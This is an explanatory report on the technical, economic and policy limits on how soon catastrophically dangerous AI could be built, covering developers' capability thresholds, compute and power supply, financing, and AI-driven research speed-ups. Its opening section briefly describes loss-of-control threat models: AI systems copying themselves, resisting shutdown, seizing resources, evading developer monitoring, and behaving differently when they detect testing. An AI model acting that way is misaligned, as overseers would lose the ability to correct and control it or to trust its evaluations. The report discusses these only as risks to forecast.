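# What limits how soon catastrophically dangerous AI could be built

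## What counts as catastrophically dangerous AI, and what could delay it

Catastrophically dangerous AI is AI that could cause or enable harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic, either because people use it to do harm deliberately or because it acts outside human control. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. How soon one of their models could become catastrophically dangerous depends on technical difficulty, money, and what companies and governments decide to do.

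### How much harm, and by what means

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

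The choice of threshold affects the estimated date, because AI could reach California's years before the other one. Criminals and faulty software have already done a billion dollars of damage without AI. OpenAI accounts for this by tracking only "net new" harms, which nobody could have caused in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.

Catastrophe in either sense falls far short of human extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Anyone arguing that AI could cause a permanent outcome has to explain why both intervention and recovery would fail. Neither explanation is needed to argue that AI could kill thousands of people, so a system may count as catastrophically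 dangerous well before anyone can make a good case that it threatens the species.

Developers usually test first for help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI distinguishes two levels of this capability. At the lower level, a model gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with basic technical training, in making a known biological or chemical threat. At the higher level, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or it runs the whole process of engineering and synthesis through connected laboratory equipment with no human involved. The lower level increases how many people could attempt an attack, while the higher level increases the harm that the worst attack could do, which OpenAI puts at millions of deaths. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could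 not rule out that their models would help novices. But making a weapon takes more than knowledge, and they note that it remains hard to tell how far material barriers still stop novices.

The most direct evidence is for large-scale cyberattack, since attacking software requires only software. A model reaches OpenAI's lower level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by running complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the higher level if it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will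 gain more.

Another danger is autonomous action that escapes human control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. The relevant abilities are a system copying itself to other machines, resisting shutdown, and acquiring money or computing power. A system need not be hostile to do any of this. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more resources and continued operation can help a system complete almost any task, though they add that this doesn't mean every capable system must seek them.

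These dangers are linked. A model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could get past its developer's monitoring and isolation, and OpenAI warns that this would compromise its ability to track every other risk.

AI that automates AI research belongs on the list because, even if it harmed no one itself, it could produce successors that are better at biology, hacking and acting alone faster than people can test them. OpenAI therefore tracks self-improvement as a separate category. The lower level is a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The higher level is fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. At that rate, a gain as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model would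 take perhaps four weeks.

People inside the companies take this route seriously. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories also wrote that it is hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress. The statement is stronger evidence of what well-placed people fear than of when it might happen.

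### How a frontier model is made

The work begins with pretraining, the largest training stage. The developer gathers and cleans an enormous amount of text and other data, then has the model predict it piece by piece. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and acquiring everything needed to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions well.

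Post-training turns a pretrained model into something useful. The main technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an automatic process strengthens whatever led to a good result. Sometimes people judge the results, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check the answer, so the developer can repeat the process a huge number of times with little human labour. Many current models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for that reasoning. Developers then add software that gives the model memory, a web browser or control of a computer.

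Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is used. A dangerous capability might therefore appear months after pretraining ends, in a model whose base version had seemed harmless.

A developer's own staff normally use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three phases, with a safety review before each move to the next. The company first trains and tests the model in isolated computing environments (research), then lets employees use it for practical work (internal deployment), and then releases it outside the company (external deployment). Internal deployment can begin well before external deployment. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the model's *System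 Card* (2026), an account of its abilities and risks, on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic kept the model from general use because, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, it would have given attackers ways into every major operating system and browser.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), in a later revision, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that also appear to have been in internal use before release. The gap between internal use and release could widen, since a model that speeds up research may be worth more to its maker as a secret than as a product. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public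 release. One interviewee described a company keeping the large model and selling smaller ones trained on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The sample is small, but the commercial argument for keeping such models internal does not depend on it.

Public releases are thus a late and incomplete record of what exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public use, because a company that uses its best model for research affects how quickly it develops later products. Outsiders cannot observe that choice. California requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that the law does not specify what information about internally used models they must disclose.

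### Two yardsticks for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The method resembles scoring a school exam whose questions differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a companion index for mathematics, in which the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)). Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Epoch scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) is at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between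 scores are meaningful.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, measures a time horizon instead. It estimates how long skilled people need to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes. Failing half the time is tolerable for an attacker with unlimited attempts, but much less so for one with a single chance.

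Neither measure tests the ability to make a pathogen or to evade control. Epoch AI cautions that both lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Both measures show faster progress since models began to write out their reasoning. A third index, built from tests that allow five attempts and no outside tools, shows no such acceleration, although it covers only about a year of models from before that change. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

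### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. The developer first describes how a model could lead to severe harm, then picks the level of capability at which that harm becomes meaningfully more likely, and tests its models against that level. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated documents setting out such commitments in 2025.

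OpenAI sets two levels for each danger, with different requirements. A model at the lower level, "High", needs tight security during development and effective safeguards before release. At the upper level, "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and the company promises to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Only a Critical rating can therefore delay the development of a model, though a High rating can delay its release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that AI companies' safety policies share.

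The company that wants to release a model defines these thresholds, runs the tests and may change the rules. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named its model Astra the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

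### What could make a dangerous system late

A system may be delayed because nobody can build it yet. Developers may lack chips, electricity or data, or face an unsolved research problem. Companies and governments can ease these limits over years by paying for power stations or more researchers, but they cannot remove them immediately just by deciding to.

Catastrophically dangerous AI may also be delayed because building it is unprofitable. A company that could train a larger model will hold off if the expected revenue does not cover the cost, or if the same training run will be much cheaper next year. This limit disappears as soon as expected revenue or costs change enough to make training the model worthwhile now.

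Builders may also wait because they have agreed to, because their own rules require it, or because a government makes them. As a modest example, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic had imposed a six-week delay on the pretraining of new frontier models. Unlike the other limits, restraint can fail for everyone if one party refuses to wait.

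Competition can shorten the delay. A developer with rivals may lose ground by not building, which weakens the economic limit, or by waiting alone, which weakens restraint. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Rivalry can also attract money for chips and power, but a power line still has to be finished before it can carry current.

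Suppose a company called Tern decides in January to build a model that can do AI research without human help. The training run needs a new data centre, which the grid operator will connect in 14 months. That wait is a technical limit, and while it lasts the other limits hardly matter. If Tern and its rivals agreed in March to start no large training runs for six months, the agreement would expire long before the data centre had power, so it would not delay Tern's model.

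In month 14 the power arrives, but the finance director objects to the run because it would cost $8 billion and bring in $5 billion, a loss of $3 billion. In a year, better chips would halve the cost and turn the loss into a profit of $1 billion, so Tern prefers to wait. Then a rival announces a similar run, and Tern now expects to lose $6 billion from its existing customers if it falls a year behind. Waiting would therefore leave it $5 billion worse off, compared with $3 billion if it builds at once, so the economic limit no longer delays the project.

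Training ends in month 20. Staff begin to use the model, and tests show that it has crossed a threshold at which Tern's own rules require safeguards. These will take five months to build, and the rival is three months behind. If Tern alone stops using its model and waits, the rival will have an equally capable one in month 23, two months before Tern's safeguards are ready, and may run it without any. If a law holds both companies to the same rule, neither can use its model until it has the safeguards. But the first dangerous model has existed inside Tern since month 20, and rules about use or release can't change that date, though a rule that stopped the training run could have.

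## Chips, electricity and money

### How money becomes training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A simple product gives it:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × utilisation

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision Meta used, so the cluster could have performed about 10²⁶ operations in that time. It performed about 4 × 10²⁵, a utilisation of 40%.

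The chips need high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that sits beside each processor), network cables, cooling, a building and a power supply. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself and 1,700 watts with its share of the other equipment, so Llama's cluster needed 27 megawatts. Today's largest sites need more than thirty times that. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

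The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, a total increase of roughly 10,000x, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. The cost of a training run has risen about 3.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5x a year since 2023, which together give roughly 5x. The trend has become harder to check because the leading companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025.

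The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At Llama's utilisation, the whole site could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is ten times as many as in the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, which was for the same company's Grok 4. But companies don't give all their chips to one run. Epoch AI has estimated that AI's demand for power splits about equally between training, experiments and running finished models for users.

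The record computing capacity for a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity grows faster because each generation of chips does more work per watt.

### What is scarcest at the moment

Rental prices suggest a shortage of chips. They used to fall by around 30% a year as the hardware improved, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Companies have also had to ration computing power. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic tightening its customers' usage limits at peak hours, and OpenAI beginning to close its video generator, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant surged.

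Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, grows 3.4x a year for a model of fixed size, while demand grows about 10x. The demand figure is shaky because it relies on traffic at Google and a rough global total, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for long, multi-step tasks had grown 4.6x in a year, which is faster than the 3.4x estimated in May but less than half the estimated growth in demand. Since the same chips can serve customers or train new models, strong demand from customers makes training more expensive.

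Memory is in especially short supply. To see why it matters, suppose a company runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Each time the model writes a token, the rack has to read 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes almost a millisecond however many people are using it. Epoch AI calculates the time in milliseconds to serve *B* users at once, if each sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, as roughly

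max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*)

where the first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. With 100 users the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the data movement 919, so a faster processor would make no difference. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 users. Reinforcement learning runs into the same problem, because the model has to write out a huge number of attempts.

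SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes this memory, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It attributes this to the technical difficulty of the most advanced processes and the long time needed to build factories, according to TechRadar's *Memory crisis could last until 2030 warns SK Hynix*. TechRadar points out that a memory seller has an interest in telling investors the shortage will last. The company's existing orders are better evidence. Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), so developers without an agreement must compete for the rest.

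The other serious shortage is of buildings with electricity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft was the only one of the four biggest spenders whose cash from operations still covered its investment that quarter, so a lack of cash doesn't explain the cut.

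A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The site also needs a large grid connection, which is hard to get even beside a power station. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts for a campus next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to hold it to 300, arguing that the arrangement would let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. A company willing to pay for new gas or solar power could expand its supply substantially, but Epoch AI expected this to take three to five years from the decision.

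Memory and powered buildings therefore look like the tightest constraints at the end of 2026. Both take years to expand, and a company can't shorten the wait much by offering more money, though it can outbid others for existing supply.

### Can the growth continue to 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a training run each physical limit would allow by 2030. Its ranges are wide:

| Limit | Assumed supply in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
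|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | modern chips and networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delays arise because a model's layers have to run one after another. A developer can compensate by processing more text in parallel, but beyond a certain point the model learns less and less from the extra text. The data estimate includes text from the web, images, video and audio. It leaves out text written by AI models, which Epoch AI thought could add a great deal.

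Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint on the size of runs, followed by chips. Such a run would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or around 6 gigawatts.

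Developers have so far kept up with this forecast and in some respects beaten it. Epoch AI assumed growth of 4x a year and now estimates 5x. Construction has also gone faster than some expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth would slow because larger clusters take longer to build, and gave the example of Meta's Hyperion site, expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The argument about lead times may still be right for later sites.

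Another reason to expect a slowdown is that frontier developers have been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI compute at perhaps 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, and the world's about 3x. If the two companies started with 20% and kept growing at 4x, they would hold around 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

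That date may come sooner. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. If the world's total computing power for AI grew 2.5x a year while the two companies' grew 4x, they would hold 80% of it in about three years. Epoch AI notes signs of further slowing in chip sales, though these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Once the developers can no longer increase their share, growing 4x a year would require the world's spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI doubts that this is possible unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

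Financial analysts expect the biggest cloud companies' capital spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If spending stayed flat, the new capacity installed each year would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.5x a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a blog post, makes a similar argument and adds that natural text will run out at about the same time. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. Their consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), so the plateau they forecast may reflect their caution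 more than what the companies will do.

### Effective compute, and what a shortage costs

A developer can also make progress on the same chips by using more efficient algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from these algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a training run of the same size has three times the effective compute.

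Estimates of this gain range from about 3x to as much as 60x a year, largely because they measure different things. The estimate of about 3x is for pretraining, and is based on how many operations older and newer methods need to reach the same log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. An estimate of about 6x is based on benchmark scores, so it includes post-training improvements that barely affect log-perplexity.

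Estimates of 16x to 60x come from comparing the compute used to train the first model to reach some level of capability with the least compute used to match it later. Unlike the first developer, a developer catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models and already knows which methods work. All these estimates also depend on guesses about training runs that companies keep secret.

The lower figures seem more relevant to the frontier. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about METR's task-length measure, estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year and cites research in which training compute grew 3x to 4x a year, which would leave about 3x for algorithms. One reason for a higher figure, also from the post, is that time horizons have grown about 10x a year since 2024, up from roughly 3x before, without a matching increase in compute growth. The post attributes this to reinforcement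 learning, which produced large gains while using only a small fraction of developers' training compute.

The post predicted that this would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show this fading yet. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the best score had kept rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering.

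How much the rate matters becomes clear when supply tightens. Suppose that a dangerous system needs a thousand times today's effective compute. If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, the wait in years is

*T* = ln 1000 ÷ (ln *c* + ln *a*)

With compute growing 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year and the wait is 2.6 years. If a chip shortage cuts compute growth to 2x a year, effective compute grows 6x a year and the wait lengthens to 3.9 years.

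| Algorithmic gain per year | Wait if compute grows 5x | Wait if compute grows 2x | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 16 months |
| 6x | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 9 months |
| 16x | 1.6 years | 2.0 years | 5 months |
| 60x | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 3 months |

So the same shortage delays developers longer when their algorithms improve slowly. Someone who expects the chip supply to hold back dangerous AI for years is also assuming that algorithmic progress will stay near the low end of these estimates. The last two rows probably underestimate the delay a shortage would cause, because they apply catch-up rates to a system that nobody has built before.

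The formula also leaves out the effect of chip supply on algorithmic progress. Researchers test their ideas on the same scarce chips, so a shortage would probably slow *a* as well as *c*, making the real delay longer than the table shows. Nobody knows whether a dangerous system would need a thousand times today's effective compute. It might need only ten times today's level, which even the slowest combination in the table would reach in under 16 months.

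### Why later builders need less

The same improvements make it cheaper each year to train a model with any given capability. Suppose the first model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.5x, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A second developer could match the model for about $220 million after one year, $50 million after two and $11 million after three. Even if chips became 30% more expensive in a year, a threefold improvement in algorithms would still more than halve the cost.

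Running a model is also getting cheaper. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, according to Epoch AI. That range is too wide to rely on any single figure for a particular dangerous capability, but even a 9x annual fall is steep.

Physical scarcity therefore holds back the first builder much more than later ones. If the first dangerous model needs a gigawatt data centre, only a handful of companies can attempt it, and they all have to wait for memory, transformers and grid connections. If algorithms then become three times as efficient each year, after three years the same capability would take one twenty-seventh of the compute. Even on the old chips, that would need less than 40 megawatts, not much more than Meta used for Llama in 2024. Many companies and most governments could find a site like that. A shortage of electricity might delay the first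 such system by a year or more but do very little to limit how many people have one a few years later.

### Could investors pull out?

This growth depends on people continuing to pay for it, and by the autumn of 2026 some had doubts. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend between $720 and $740 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from a little over $640 billion in their January plans. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow, meaning that they invested more cash than their businesses brought in. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which capital spending at these four companies and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year, and operating cash flow by about 23%.

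The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published those results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. In a Bank of America survey of fund managers in November, 52% expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports its own survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, none of whom planned to reduce their AI budgets. That survey ended in July, and the executives could easily change their plans in a recession. Still, the big spenders' ability to pay depends more on their customers' budgets than on fund managers' opinions.

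Lenders have been more willing than shareholders to provide money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that finances data centres and chips for Anthropic, most of it for a programme that the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt goes to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, has promised to cover much of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders with that protection accept 5.75% interest. Those without it, who are also repaid last, lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%.

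Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for 2026, but the loans are weaker evidence that financing would hold up in a downturn. Broadcom and Google support this lending because they profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips. If demand for AI collapsed, they would lose sales just as they had to honour their guarantees, and there might be no one to guarantee the next round of loans. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, describes capital rather than chips as the main bottleneck for such firms. These companies have no search or online retail business to pay for their data centres. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons compute growth might depart from its current trend.

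Even a real withdrawal of funding would take time to slow training. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, along with $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and similar obligations. Most data centres under construction would still open, and the chips in existing ones would keep working. If spending merely stopped growing, each year's purchases would still add about 1.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's. A developer short of money could also move chips from serving customers to training, though it would lose revenue.

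On the earlier assumptions, if training compute stopped growing altogether, the thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years instead of 2.6 with algorithms improving 3x a year, and 3.9 years instead of 2.0 with algorithms improving 6x. A financial crash could therefore delay the gain by about two to four years, far longer than a shortage that only slows the growth of compute. But the crash would have to last, because if investors came back after 18 months, cheaper chips and better algorithms would let them fund the same model for a fraction of its original price.

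## How far AI research can speed itself up

The last section treated algorithmic progress as steady, at perhaps 3x a year. But AI systems now do part of the research behind that progress. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, a dangerous system could be built earlier even if nobody bought more chips.

### The loop, one turn at a time

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four kinds of work: coming up with ideas and choosing between them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. For example, a team might suspect that a different mixture of training data would produce a better model. Someone has to think of the mixture and write the code that assembles it. The team then trains small models on the old and new mixtures and works out whether the difference between the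 models is real. If it is, the new mixture goes into the next full training run.

AI can help at every step of AI research, though so far it has helped most with writing code. There is less evidence that it can help choose which ideas to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts.

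The company then uses the newly trained model to help develop its successor. The new model writes better code than the previous one, needs less correction, and can handle longer tasks. The company can also run many copies of it day and night, if it has enough chips. So the second cycle starts with more research capacity than the first. Whether it also produces a bigger improvement depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find.

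Anthropic has published several measurements of its models' progress at parts of AI research. In one benchmark, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In another test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's least-specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Tom's Hardware, which reported the last three figures, notes that nobody has audited them and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

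A research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress. None of these numbers measures it, and it is almost always much smaller than the gain on any single task. If a researcher spends half the day coding, an assistant that made coding instantaneous would only double the time available for everything else, and the researcher would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

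### When ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists have a standard way of writing this down. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *R* the amount of research effort, both set to 1 today. The yearly growth rate of efficiency is then

*g* = *g*₀ × *R* ÷ *A*^*d*

where *g*₀ is today's growth rate and *d* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *d* is 0, they don't get harder at all. If *d* is 1, a company whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. Companies have usually found that extra effort by hiring.

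AI offers another source of effort. Suppose AI systems did all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* would grow in step with *A*. The growth rate would become *g*₀ × *A*^(1−*d*), and everything would depend on whether *d* is above or below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency took six months, the next three would go like this:

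| How fast ideas get harder | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total time for a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.5 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 15 months |
| *d* = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| *d* = 1.5 | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months | 43 months |

In the top row, the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, while in the bottom row progress slows down even though AI researchers keep improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses which of these to expect.

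The table doesn't account for later AI researchers probably being better as well as more numerous, which would speed up progress. It also leaves out any limit that would slow progress down. If the doublings in the top row kept shortening at the same rate, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months. That can't happen, so some other limit must slow progress before then, and the most obvious candidate is the supply of chips for experiments.

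### When experiments need chips

A thousand brilliant researchers who share one computer will mostly be waiting for the computer. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A common formula for combining two inputs, here given equal shares, is

*Y* = (½*L*^*r* + ½*C*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (*s* − 1) ÷ *s*

*Y* is research output, *L* is research labour (human or AI) and *C* is compute for experiments, all set to 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *s* is close to 0, labour and compute are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When *s* reaches 1, the formula becomes √(*LC*), and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

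Now hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. For any *s* below 1, *r* is negative, so *L*^*r* shrinks to nothing and only the compute term remains. Output can never exceed

2^(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

If *s* is 0.5, the ceiling is 2, so unlimited AI researchers would at most double research output. If *s* is about 0.83, the exponent is 5 and the ceiling is 32. Modestly different estimates of *s* therefore imply either a feedback loop that barely matters or one that could compress decades of research into a year or so.

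| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if *s* = 0.5 | Output if *s* = 0.83 | Output if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 6.0x | 10x |
| 1,000x | 2.0x | 10x | 32x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 32x | No limit |

The top row shows why people disagree so much about this. When AI has only doubled research labour, every version of the formula predicts nearly the same output, so a company could go through years of modest speed-ups without learning which version applied to it.

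Labour can plausibly replace a good deal of compute, because better researchers choose better experiments, learn more from small ones, and write code that does the same work on fewer chips, as in Anthropic's 52-fold test. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers can find that out only by training a large one.

If a company doubles its compute for experiments, the ceiling on what it can get from unlimited labour also doubles, whatever the value of *s*.

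### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view rather than METR's, estimated how much this would increase research output. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, then in the simplest model the researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

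This result hardly changes with how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much would require each hour of coding to be about 23 times as productive. That frees so much time for thinking that their output still rises 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, they will have produced much of the extra code by spending more hours on it, and the answer is 2.9x. (This is a different elasticity from the one between labour and compute, so Kwa's result doesn't settle which column of the table is right.)

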